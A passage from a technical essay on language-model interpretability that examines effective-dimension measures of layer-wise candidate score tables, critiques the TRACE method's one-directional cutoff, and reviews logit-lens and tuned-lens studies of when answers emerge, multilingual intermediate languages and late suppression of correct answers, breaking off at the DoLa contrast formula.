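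The jump from 1.15 to 1.88 comes from the multipliers of the A–C pattern, which are 3, 5, 7 and 9. Their average is 6, so most of the pattern's strength comes from a constant lead of A over C, which contributes 2 × 4 × 6² = 288 to the squared score of 328. The remaining 40 comes from changes between layers.

Layer centering subtracts the average, and the multipliers become −3, −1, 1 and 3. The B pattern's multipliers already average zero, so its 24 stays. With 40 and 24 the two directions are now comparable:

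$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(40+24)^2}{40^2+24^2}=1.88.$$

A preference that never changes with depth therefore counts as one strong direction after candidate centering and as nothing after double centering. The candidate-centered value describes the preferences themselves, while the double-centered value describes how they change. If a model's answer were already settled before the first layer in the table, the candidate-centered value would be close to 1, but the double-centered value could be anything up to the maximum because only noise would be left to measure. It makes sense to also report how much of the squared score remains after layer centering, which in the example is 64 of 352, or 18%.

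Rescaling the candidate-centered columns to equal length, so that the late layers no longer dominate, raises the value from 1.15 to 1.25.

### Other ways to count directions

Studies of neural networks use several similar measures, often under the name "effective rank". The entropy-based version takes the shares $p_k$ and computes

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big).$$

Like the participation ratio, it gives 1 for a single direction and $r$ for $r$ equal ones, but it gives small directions more weight. There are two conventions for the shares, and *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses both in a study of video models. One measure, called RankMe, uses the singular values themselves, and another uses their squares, after centering and standardizing the data. Stable rank, which is simpler, divides the total squared score by the largest squared singular value.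 This gives $1/p_1$, so it ignores how the rest of the squared score is distributed.

| Measure | Raw | Candidate-centered | Double-centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Effective dimension | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.88 |
| Entropy, squared singular values | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.94 |
| Entropy, singular values | 1.78 | 1.68 | 1.98 |
| Rank | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The first three rows and the rank always come in this order from smallest to largest, because each measure gives the weaker directions more weight than the one before. Candidate centering lowers the entropy-based value without squaring from 1.78 to 1.68, but raises every other fractional measure in the table. Readers can't compare an "effective rank 1.7" from a study with other values unless they know which formula and centering the study used.

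There is no strong argument for preferring any of these choices for candidate tables. The participation ratio is easy to compute and to prove things about. It is insensitive to weak directions, which is useful if those are mostly noise but a drawback if an answer that matters to the analyst moves only a little.

### Who can lead in a rank-one table

If a candidate-centered table has rank one, every entry is a product of a candidate's place in the pattern and the layer's multiplier:

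$$x_{i,\ell}=u_i w_\ell.$$

The candidate with the largest $u_i$ leads at layers where $w_\ell$ is positive. The order reverses where $w_\ell$ is negative, so the candidate with the smallest $u_i$ leads. All candidates tie where $w_\ell$ is zero. Apart from ties, then, only the candidates with the largest and smallest $u_i$ can lead. With the pattern (2, 1, −3) for "Google", "Apple" and "Nokia", "Google" leads when $w_\ell$ is positive and "Nokia" leads when it is negative, so "Apple" never leads.

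An effective dimension of exactly 1 limits which answers can lead, but the lead can still change any number of times.

Values slightly above 1 don't even limit the leaders. Consider these invented scores:

| Candidate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −3 | 0 | 3 |

A leads at layer 1, B at layer 2 and C at layer 3. After candidate centering, the effective dimension is only 1.11, because the large swing between A and C outweighs B's small, steady advantage. The earlier table, in which A leads at every layer, has a higher value of 1.15. Ranade reports 1.113 for a real case with one leader, a question that Qwen3-14B got wrong even though the true answer led at every layer before the last. That value is calculated from only those layers. A table with one leader can therefore have nearly the same effective dimension as a table with three.

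The rule about the two ends also depends on candidate centering. Double centering turns B's row in the small table into zeros and makes A's and C's rows negatives of each other. The resulting table has rank one and an effective dimension of exactly 1, even though three different candidates led.

### Shuffled layers give the same value

Suppose someone puts the layers of a table in a different order. In matrix terms, this multiplies $X$ by a permutation matrix $P$, for which $PP^{\top}$ is the identity. The Gram matrix is then

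$$(XP)(XP)^{\top}=XPP^{\top}X^{\top}=XX^{\top}.$$

The effective dimension depends only on the Gram matrix, so reordering the layers doesn't change it. This is also true after double centering, because a candidate's mean over the layers doesn't depend on their order. If the layers in the table for A, B and C were reversed, A's lead over C would shrink from 18 to 6 instead of growing, but the effective dimension would still be 1.15.

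Reversing the sign of every score in one column, like reordering the columns, leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so a layer at which all preferences flip counts the same as a layer at which they hold. The effective dimension therefore can't show when an answer took the lead, whether the change was sudden or gradual, or which answer came first. Answering those questions requires measures that use the layers in sequence.

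### What TRACE's cutoff separates

Ranade uses the effective dimension to sort questions into two groups. TRACE then corrects each group differently, based on a theorem about which corrections each group allows. A question counts as one-directional if its effective dimension is at most 1.0015, a strict threshold that allows only about 0.075% of a table's squared score to fall outside the main pattern.

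The exact cutoff seems to matter little as long as it is above 1. With a cutoff of exactly 1, TRACE lowered accuracy in five of the 45 combinations of model and benchmark, but with cutoffs from 1.0005 to about 1.05 it lowered accuracy in none. The likely reason is rounding, since a two-candidate table should give exactly 1 but a computer may return a slightly higher value.

For each of the 15 models, 68.4% of the questions count as one-directional. The models come from eight families and range in size from Gemma-3-1B, with about a billion parameters, to GPT-OSS-120B. Such different models are unlikely to form their answers in one direction equally often.

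The 68.4% figure is the unweighted mean of the shares for three benchmarks. Two of them, the question-answering and summarization parts of HaluEval, have two candidates for every question, so 100% of their questions are one-directional by the proof above. The third, TruthfulQA, has questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and its share averages 5.26% across the models. Counting every question equally would give 57.4%, because TruthfulQA has 817 questions and each part of HaluEval has 500.

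Only the 5.26% could contain information about the models, and the published figures imply that it barely varies between them. It corresponds to 43 of the 817 questions. A model with 41 such questions would have an overall share of 68.3%, and one with 44 would have 68.5%, so each model must have 42 or 43. Since the average is 5.26%, at least 14 of the 15 models must have exactly 43.

These are probably TruthfulQA's two-candidate questions. The benchmark's questions have between two and 13 candidate answers, although *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post by its creators, describes the format as one correct answer with four or five incorrect ones. For example, the question about what happens to hair and fingernails after death has two candidates, that nothing in particular happens and that they keep growing. Two-candidate questions necessarily pass the cutoff on every model. A question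 with five candidates would pass on every model only if 99.9% of its squared score followed one pattern in each of the 15 models, which differ in training and depth.

Ranade doesn't report how many questions have two candidates, so the match is an inference from the counts. Counting those questions in the dataset would confirm or refute it. A longer list with only two distinct answers would also give exactly 1, because identical answers have identical rows, but that result would also be due to the list.

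Ranade acknowledges that the constant share reflects the candidate lists and not the architecture of the models. On these three benchmarks, the effective dimension almost certainly does no more than count candidates, although the paper presents it as a geometric test that does. Asking whether a question has more than two candidates would very probably sort the questions the same way, without any decomposition. TRACE may still benefit from treating the two groups differently, but that benefit isn't evidence that the models process the questions differently.

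The one-directional share depends little on the model. On TruthfulQA, it would rise from 5.26% to 100% for every model if each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. TruthfulQA's creators now recommend this format, and *Truth Neurons* (2025) uses it. One reason for the change is that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the older answer lists without seeing the questions.

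### Making the values comparable

The uncut values could still be informative. Two questions with five candidates each can have different values anywhere between 1 and 4, and the difference depends partly on the model, but also on the choice of candidates.

Suppose the analyst adds a very unlikely candidate D to the A, B and C table, with a raw score of −30 at every layer. The other three candidates' scores don't change, but the gap between D and the rest becomes by far the largest feature of the table, and the effective dimension falls from 1.15 to 1.02. Double centering reduces the problem, but the effective dimension still falls from 1.88 to 1.53.

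Paraphrased answers can also lower the value. According to the same post, many of TruthfulQA's reference answers are rewordings of others. For a question about an artist named Hillary, the incorrect candidates are "Hillary Clinton.", "She is Hillary Clinton." and "Hillary Rodham Clinton." Such answers will tend to gain and lose support together, so a list of four may behave more like a list of two.

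The residual stream itself also pushes the values down. Each layer adds to what the earlier layers wrote, so neighboring layers have similar scores even if their additions are unrelated. To see how strong this effect is, suppose that every candidate starts at zero and each layer adds an independent random amount to its score. With many candidates and many layers, the squared singular values after candidate centering fall off in proportion to $1/(k-\tfrac12)^2$, and the effective dimension approaches

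$$\frac{\left(\sum_{k\ge1}(k-\tfrac12)^{-2}\right)^2}{\sum_{k\ge1}(k-\tfrac12)^{-4}}=\frac{(\pi^2/2)^2}{\pi^4/6}=1.5.$$

After double centering they fall off in proportion to $1/k^2$, and the limit is 2.5. Both limits hold even with hundreds of candidates, where the maximum is in the hundreds. Starting the table in the middle of the model, as Ranade does, lowers the candidate-centered limit further, because the scores are already far apart at the first layer and those differences remain in all later layers.

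So a value of 1.3 is no evidence that the model has one coherent preference that strengthens with depth, because accumulated noise can produce it too. Shuffling the layers can't provide a chance baseline, because it leaves the value unchanged. It's better to compare the measured value with those from simulated tables that have the same number of candidates and layers, and random steps as large as the real ones. Without such a baseline, the effective dimension is safest for comparing questions that have the same candidates, such as "yes", "no" and a third option, and use the same layers and centering.

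### The rank of outputs over many prompts

Several studies report that language models have "low-rank" structure, but the matrices they measure differ from a candidate table. In October 2025, for example, Golowich and colleagues built a matrix that compares a model's final outputs across many texts, so it doesn't show how scores change across layers.

They used up to 10,000 beginnings of texts and as many continuations. The full matrix would have been too large to store, so they kept the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation. For OLMo-7b, an open model, the singular values followed a power law:

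$$\sigma_k\propto k^{-0.536}.$$

The hundredth singular value is then about a twelfth of the first. The values never drop to zero, so the matrix has no natural rank, and approximations of it improve as they keep more directions. The effective dimension can still be small. For 1,000 singular values that followed this law exactly, it would be about 24.

Some low-rank structure is unavoidable. For a single next token, the logits are the unembedding matrix times a vector, so the rank of a matrix of logits can't exceed the number of entries in that vector. Golowich and colleagues point out that this limit doesn't explain their result, because it doesn't carry over to longer continuations. The structure they found was also absent at the start of training and appeared early on. To generate text using this structure, they expressed one prompt's outputs as a weighted sum of the outputs for unrelated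 prompts, some of them nonsense. The same weights then produced coherent continuations of the original prompt.

The rank needed depends on the accuracy required. A follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), measured how the average error of the best approximation falls as its rank grows. For the smaller model OLMo2-1b, the error was roughly proportional to the rank to the power −0.1, for ranks between 5 and 500. At that rate, keeping 100 times as many directions reduces the error by only 37%. The paper's main theorem shows that an algorithm can learn a model efficiently from its outputs, but it assumes that the error falls much faster than this.

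Low rank in these matrices means that a model's outputs for different prompts are related to one another. None of this constrains a candidate table, where the scores inside the model for one question could still cross many times or not at all.

### The paths of hidden states

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied hidden states at each layer. They cut Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token passages and ran them through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. After each layer, they collected the vector at each passage's last position and computed the SVD of the resulting matrix. Each of the 24 decompositions describes how the passages differ at one depth.

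Their way of counting directions has an advantage over the measures above because it tests the effect on the model's output. They kept only the strongest $K$ directions after each layer and checked how much the output changed. With 256 of the 1,024 directions, the KL divergence from the original output was about 10% of the divergence between the outputs for unrelated passages. This test would detect a direction that matters to the output despite having small singular values, while a participation ratio would not.

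The 256 directions rotate slightly from one layer to the next, and by the last layer they have rotated too far for any fixed set of 256 to work at every layer. This agrees with the gradual drift in covariance that Belrose and colleagues found. Sarfati and colleagues describe the result as a curved surface of about 256 dimensions within the full space.

Training produces at least some of this geometry. In a model with random weights, the paths were nearly straight and parallel. Random tokens sent through the trained model followed a path close to that of real text, but a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer.

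Knowing that the hidden states need 256 directions doesn't determine the effective dimension of a candidate table, which could be 1 or 3 for four answers. The lens reduces each hidden state to a few scores, and candidate centering leaves at most $n-1$ independent numbers per layer for $n$ answers. Those numbers may depend on directions along which the hidden states hardly vary across the passages of *Walden*.

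## When the answer takes the lead

Analysts define the layer at which an answer emerges in several ways. Suppose the model's final choice ranks 2, 1, 4, 2, 1, 1 over six layers. It first leads at layer 2, improves most at layer 4, and leads for good from layer 5. All three definitions appear in studies of timing, so two studies can report different depths for identical trajectories.

### Earlier accounts

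Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighboring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Most changes did little damage, though deleting the first layer was catastrophic. From this and other measurements, they proposed four overlapping stages. The model first joins tokens into words and names, then builds up features of the text. From about halfway it turns these features into predictions, and at the end it removes features that only add noise. During the second stage, logit-lens readings moved little toward the final prediction. Lad and colleagues took this to mean that the model was not yet making a prediction, but the readings would look the same if it were making one that the lens couldn't read.

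Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, studied when each place in the final ranking settles. A token's saturation layer is the one after which its place no longer changes. In GPT-2 XL, the top token tended to settle first, then the second, and so on down to the fifth. The team counted only positions where the top token had settled within the first 85% of the layers.

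The same order appeared in a GPT-2 XL with random weights, down to the fourth token. Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that the order is inherent in the architecture. Another possible reason is that the highest scores are further apart than the lower ones. If scores are independent draws from an exponential distribution, the expected gap between the $k$-th highest score and the next is proportional to $1/k$. On average, the gap below first place is three times the gap below third place, so small additions in late layers change first place less often than third. An orderly sequence is therefore weak evidence of anything the model has learned.

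### Common words first

Both of those studies used the logit lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) instead applied the tuned lens to four open models with up to eight billion parameters, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent in the corpus more than 75% of the time, though those ten tokens make up only about a third of the model's final predictions. Across the models, 60–80% of the early top tokens had been replaced by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine", in which early layers predict common words because little context is available, and later layers revise those predictions.

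The logit lens gives the opposite result, with mostly rare tokens ranked first in early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's failure at that depth. Most tokens in the vocabulary are rare, so a nearly arbitrary pick will usually be a rare token.

They also checked whether the tuned lens was producing the common words itself. In Pythia 6.9B, the lens's average probability for each token matched the model's output, even in early layers. They then retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers.

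The first check rules out a lens that overrates common words, but it doesn't show that the model is guessing. If an early vector held no information about the next token, a tuned lens could do no better than give every token its average probability. The most common token would then rank first at every position, and the averages would match the output perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues found that the early tuned lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to this. The retrained lens is harder to explain this way, because predicting "the" no longer helped it much, though that test covered only one token.

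Different kinds of token also reached the top at very different depths. When the model's next word was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top around layer 5 in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first reached it closer to layer 20. Some of this difference must come from the lens favoring common words in early layers, since a lens that always ranks "the" first is right from the first layer whenever the answer is "the". Using the last time a token reached the top instead of the first gave similar results.

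For correct factual answers of three tokens, such as "New York City", the first token reached the top of Pythia's ranking around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once "New York" is in the context, "City" is easy to predict. So when a score table averages over an answer's tokens, an early rise in the average may come entirely from the last token, at a depth where the lens doesn't yet show the first one.

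Gupta and colleagues found that models answer multiple-choice questions in two steps. Over roughly the first half of the layers, the valid options, such as A, B, C and D, rise to be among the highest-ranked tokens in the vocabulary. The model then chooses between them in the second half. On MMLU, Pythia's top option kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers.

They also ran a test without the lens. They took the vector at the last position of a sentiment question, which the model answers with "positive" or "negative", and substituted it for the vector at the same layer of an MMLU question. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered with a letter. From some middle layer on, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. In three of the four models, this change came at about the depth where all the options first ranked at the top under the tuned lens. In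 Llama 3 8B it did not, because tokens that were not options, such as "neutral" or a lowercase letter, stayed near the top until late layers.

The swap shows when the last position becomes committed to a kind of answer, such as a letter. It doesn't show whether the model selects a specific letter, such as "B", at a later layer, because the result would be the same if both happened at once. Swapping vectors between two MMLU questions with different answers would better test when the model selects its answer.

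### The decision layer

*The Hard Decision Layer* uses the logit lens to look for the depth at which the model makes that choice. It tests four instruction-tuned models on four question sets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (questions that require combining facts), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). Each model is tested on 100 random questions from each set, with four options per question.

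For every question, *The Hard Decision Layer* takes the option that scores highest at the output, whether or not it is correct, and follows its rank among the four. If $\bar r_\ell$ is the average of these ranks at layer $\ell$, the decision layer is

$$\ell^{*}=\arg\max_{\ell}\left[\bar r_{\ell-1}-\bar r_{\ell}\right],$$

the layer at which the average rank improves most. Rank 1 is the best, so an improvement is a drop. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would select the layer where the eventual answer loses the most ground. This appears to be a slip, since the verbal definition and the published ranks both fit the version above.

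The table shows the percentage of questions for which the top-scoring option was correct before the decision layer, at that layer, and at the output. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Decision layer | CommonsenseQA | QASC | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 26, 87, 86 | 31, 70, 72 | 23, 58, 61 | 24, 40, 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 (SuperGPQA: 23) | 24, 63, 80 | 28, 59, 74 | 25, 45, 59 | 29, 41, 32 |
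| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 45, 68, 76 | 38, 56, 62 | 30, 46, 49 | 27, 33, 37 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 (SuperGPQA: 33) | 30, 56, 72 | 27, 51, 67 | 32, 45, 47 | 27, 36, 41 |

Qwen's results fit the idea of a single decision very well. On CommonsenseQA, its accuracy jumps from 26% to 87% at layer 25 and then hardly changes. On QASC, the eventual answer's average rank falls from 2.31, close to the 2.5 expected by chance, to 1.04.

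The other models fit it less well. On MMLU-Pro, Llama's eventual answer has an average rank of 1.97 at the decision layer, so it does not yet rank first consistently. Mistral's accuracy on CommonsenseQA is already 45% before its decision layer, more than four standard errors above chance. Some layer always has the largest improvement, so the definition yields a decision layer even when an answer's rank improves steadily. The paper's captions are also inconsistent about whether the "before" and "at" figures describe single layers or averages over all earlier and later layers. If they are averages, the change at the decision layer may be less abrupt than it appears.

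Within each model, the jump comes at nearly the same layer across datasets, except on SuperGPQA, where it moves from layer 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. Both models do poorly on these questions, so the jump is small and hard to locate. Llama's accuracy reaches 41% at layer 23 and ends at 32%. With 100 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points.

Fine-tuning barely moved the decision layer either. The study trained Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 questions per dataset with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The decision layer stayed the same in seven of eight cases. In the eighth, Llama on SuperGPQA, it moved earlier, from layer 23 to layer 18. But the gains in accuracy did not always appear at the decision layer. On QASC, Qwen improved by 9 points at layer 25 and 8 at the output, but on MMLU-Pro, Llama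 improved by 6 points at the output and got 5 points worse at layer 18, so its gain came from later layers.

Using three or five options on QASC, or labeling the options with Arabic or Roman numerals, also left the layer unchanged in both models. But the labels did affect the lens's accuracy before that layer. On the same questions, Llama's accuracy there was 43% with Arabic numerals and 28% with letters.

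The paper interprets this stability as evidence that the decision layer is a property of the architecture. Brief LoRA training is a weak test of that, since it changes the model only slightly. Llama and Mistral both have 32 layers, yet their decision layers differ, so training probably affects the position too. The position could also depend on the prompt, which ends the same way for every dataset. Relative to depth, the decision layer comes earlier in the larger models (56% in Llama against 80% in Granite), but four models from four developers are too few to establish a trend.

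The paper also proposes removing the layers after the decision layer, which would cut 44% of Llama's layers. The lens reading at layer 18 would then become the model's output. If the figures describe single layers, Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA would fall from 80% to 63%.

The evidence is more limited for text without a list of options. On math word problems, Qwen's next token also tended to settle around layer 25, though less sharply, and the tokens ranked below it showed no clear pattern.

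### Three phases under a trained lens

A trained lens can show the final token much earlier. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned-lens maps for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote each map's matrix as $I + A_\ell$, so that setting both $A_\ell$ and the constant to zero gives the logit lens. The SVD of $A_\ell$ identifies the directions in which the lens corrects the vector most strongly. Lombardo and colleagues kept the strongest 5–15% of these directions at each layer and measured how closely they aligned with the next layer's strongest directions.

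The alignment rises in the early layers, stays high through the middle and falls toward the end. Two breakpoints divide the model into three phases:

| Phase | Average share of depth | Final token on top, trained lens | Final token on top, logit lens | Effective rank of the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8% | About 20%, rising to 35% | About 1% | Rises to its peak |
| 2 | 59.0% | Rises to about 56% | 3–10% | Roughly level |
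| 3 | 21.2% | Still rising | 30–50% | Roughly level |

The paper gives the trained lens's first-layer figure as about 20% in one place and 28–33% in another. Even the lower figure is far above the logit lens's.

Effective rank here counts the directions that residual-stream vectors occupy across many tokens, so it differs from the effective dimension of a candidate table. According to the paper's summary, the rank expands, stabilizes and then concentrates. In the detailed results, the third-phase drop is in the rank of what the layers add to the residual stream, and it occurs in seven of the eight models. These additions also become up to ten times larger.

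Lombardo and colleagues infer that the first phase stores several candidates in overlapping directions, the second raises one above the others, and the third converts it into a form that the unembedding can decode. They acknowledge that the evidence for this interpretation is correlational. In deeper models, the middle phase takes up most of the extra layers.

The procedure partly determines the number of phases, because it looks for one breakpoint in each half of the model and so would find three phases in almost any profile. In the procedure's favor, simple single-peaked curves fit the profiles well, and the breakpoints change little when the analysis keeps more or fewer directions.

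The alignment measure also ignores the size of the correction. In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, $A_\ell$ was close to zero. If that is also true of these eight models, the strongest directions of the early corrections may be mostly noise, which would make neighboring layers look dissimilar. The logit lens becomes accurate near the output, so the corrections should shrink again there. Part of the rise and fall could therefore come from the size of the corrections rather than from how the model forms its prediction.

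### A late choice or a late translation

One study finds answers at chance level until more than halfway through the model, while the other finds that the token the model finally predicts already ranks first at a fifth of positions in the first layer. The tasks explain some of the difference. Many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict from the preceding word, but the letter of a correct multiple-choice option is not. A model could rank the easy tokens first from the start and still choose between A and B only in later layers.

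The late jump is ambiguous, though, because the logit lens shows only what the unembedding can already decode. Suppose that by layer 15 the vector encodes that the second option is correct, in a direction unrelated to the rows for A to D, and that layer 25 converts this into the letter B. The lens would rank the four letters roughly at random up to layer 24 and then put B first. It would show the same jump if nothing in the vector favored any option until layer 25. Lombardo and colleagues' results make it plausible that the answer is present before the jump, since the logit lens misses most of what the trained lens recovers in the middle layers.

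But the trained lens's early hits may only reflect common word pairs. "States" often follows "United", and the lens can learn such pairs from its training text even if the early vector contains little more than the current word. Always guessing the same common word would not reach 20%, so the early vectors must contain some useful information. A better baseline would be to guess the token that most often follows the current one. Only hits beyond that baseline would be evidence that the model had used more of the context.

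Gupta and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment comes closest to a shared test, because it applies a tuned lens to lettered questions. The choice between letters again came in the second half of the model, so the late timing doesn't depend entirely on the logit lens. The tuned lens could still have missed an earlier choice, because its maps are fitted to ordinary text and may not translate a signal such as "second option" into a letter. The decision layer is therefore best treated as the latest point by which much of the choice has become readable. To find out whether the choice existed earlier, researchers would need to change the vectors in the middle layers and watch the output.

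### Answers in two languages

In a multilingual model, the same answer can lead in one language at earlier layers and in another at later ones. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 models tasks such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese. They used the logit lens to track the Chinese word and its English equivalent, "flower", choosing words that are a single token in both languages. About 90% of Llama 2's training text was in English and 0.13% in Chinese.

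On translation and fill-in-the-blank prompts, neither the English nor the Chinese word for the answer had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly, overtook it and jumped in the last five layers. This happened in all three model sizes (32, 40 and 80 layers). When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese word's probability rose alongside that of its English equivalent.

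The depth at which the answer appears therefore depends on what counts as the answer. In a table with a row only for the Chinese word, it would appear almost at the end. If the row added up the word's probabilities in both languages, the answer would appear from around the middle, after which the model mainly changes the language.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers work with concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They don't conclude that the model translates everything into English first. They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to reproduce the final, non-English prediction and could hide the English stage they were looking for.

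The intermediate language can be one other than English. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) applied the logit lens to the second half of the layers in three models and found that LLM-jp-3, trained on Japanese and English, often favored Japanese there, even for some English questions. It also tested whether keeping to one internal language correlates with better accuracy. On questions about culture and geography, the correlations ranged from −0.97 to 0.98. Each came from only five settings, and in many of these the model answered almost nothing correctly, so the test provides little evidence either way.

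The measured strength of the English stage also depends on the method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared methods on up to 12 models and 27 languages. In translations between non-English languages, Llama 2 often assigned a high probability to the English version of the answer. Aya-23 did so less, and Apertus, the most multilingual of the three, did so least.

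For prompts with no fixed answer, Bayazit and colleagues generated short continuations from the intermediate layers and identified their language. The logit lens produced much more English than the tuned lens, which favored the language of the prompt. Wendler and colleagues had expected this because of how the tuned lens is trained.

A third method grouped each layer's vectors into one cluster per language, without using the output scores, and checked which cluster each new vector resembled. It also detected less English than the logit lens, especially between 50% and 75% of the depth, so the tuned lens's training can't be the only reason for the difference. But a vector can lie in the Turkish cluster even when the lens ranks an English word first, so resembling vectors from Turkish text doesn't mean favoring a Turkish next word.

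## Answers that lead early and lose late, and attempts to recover them

When Llama 2 translates into Chinese, the English word often leads in the middle layers and then correctly loses to the Chinese word. In other cases, the answer that loses may be the right one. If a model often formed the right answer partway through and lost it in the last layers, reading an earlier layer could correct the error without retraining. Several methods attempt this, but the evidence for such losses is mixed, and the most ambitious, Ranade's TRACE, gets much of its gain in ways that don't require the model to have formed the right answer.

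### Counting letters

Language models are bad at counting letters, such as how many times "i" occurs in "distribution". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 such questions. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%. The models did little better. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" almost every time, while Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers about evenly, whatever the word.

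The team then trained probes, which are linear classifiers that predict the count from a layer's vector, and tested them on words not in the training data. At the word's last token, the probes were right more than 80% of the time at most layers, even when the model answered wrongly. At the prompt's last token, where the model makes its prediction, their accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%. The vectors at the word's last token therefore contain much of the information needed, but some of it is lost before it reaches the prompt's last token.

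A probe is trained on labeled examples, so it may detect a count that the logit lens misses. Datta and colleagues used the lens to measure the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the correct one, averaged over about 100 wrongly answered prompts. This gap widened in the final layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer's MLP added about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention 9 and its MLP 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP added 7.5 points, nearly all of the widening. The researchers call these components a "negative circuit" that suppresses the correct answer.

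A widening gap between the wrong and right answers is weak evidence that the right one was suppressed. If both start at 1%, and the wrong answer ends at 55% and the right one at 25%, the gap grows from 0 to 30 points even though the right answer's probability has risen 25-fold. The gap also has to be positive at the output, because the average includes only cases the model answered wrongly. Datta and colleagues do not name any layer at which the correct count led under the lens.

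Qwen's last layers may simply push toward "1" whatever the word is. On the one-third of prompts where 1 is correct, that push would look like support for the correct answer. Since the candidates are always 1, 2 and 3, an analyst could subtract each count's mean score over all the prompts. This would remove a constant push and show whether any preference for the correct count survives to the output.

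### Words the model must not say

Rana's study of forbidden words contains a much clearer late reversal, but the word that loses is one the model was told not to use. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers numbered 0 to 27, to answer questions in one word, such as what the capital of France is. Each question appeared both with and without an instruction not to use the natural answer, here "Paris".

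Up to layer 21, the lens gave the forbidden word almost no probability. Rana then looked at the 903 prompts on which the model would have said the word with a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction. The model followed the instruction on 465 of them. On those prompts, the word's probability rose, peaked around layer 25 and fell to 0.22 at the output, compared with 0.93 without the instruction. On the other 438, it kept rising and reached 0.86, compared with 0.94 without the instruction.

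Direct logit attribution shows that the last layer's MLP raised the forbidden word's logit in both groups, by 9.7 when the model obeyed and by 12.4 when it didn't. Attention lowered it by 1.2 and 0.8 logits. So the main difference when the model obeyed was that the MLP raised "Paris" less, while attention lowered it only slightly more.

Rana also replaced the last position's vector in the instructed run with the vector from the run without the instruction. The swap made almost no difference up to layer 17. In a sample of prompts where the model obeyed, it raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. The layer 27 figure had to come out this way, because no layer comes after it and the swap reproduces the other run's output. The layer 26 result is informative because one more layer still acts on the vector. In the failures, the swap lowered the probability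 by up to 0.15, so there the instruction had made the word more likely. This fits the study as a whole, where naming the word raised its probability in 27% of all failures and 13% of successes.

A method that restores whatever led around layer 25 would make this model say "Paris" just after a user had asked it not to.

### Confident errors with no early lead

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked for early signs of error in answers to factual questions. They counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. Across 22,267 questions and five pairs of models, the instruction-tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many of these errors as their base models.

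They then used the logit lens on confident wrong answers and equally confident right ones. In both groups, the token the model finally chose took the lead for good only after about 85% of the model's depth. The margin of the wrong answers stayed near zero until then and later grew past 4 logits. The two groups' trajectories nearly coincided through the middle layers, so those layers showed no sign of an error. The correct name was usually far down the vocabulary ranking.

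Selecting both groups for high final confidence makes their trajectories end alike, but it doesn't force the middle layers to match. A stronger reason for caution is that many of the errors concerned obscure people and things, and for the lens analysis of instruction-tuned models, the team kept only errors that the model repeated when sampled several times. The model may never have learned those facts, in which case it had no correct answer to lose in later layers. TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, where a model has probably seen the right answer in training and could plausibly represent both that answer and the misconception.

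The depth at which an answer leads also depends on what it is compared with. A true answer can rank first among seven listed candidates but 10,000th in the whole vocabulary, so an early lead in a candidate table is consistent with what Huang and colleagues found.

### Contrasting layers and extending trends

The best-known attempt to use the layers for correction is *DoLa* (2023), by Chuang and colleagues. It compares the final layer's probability $p_L$ for each token with that from an earlier layer $m$:

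$$F(v)=\log p_L(v)-\log p_m(v).$$

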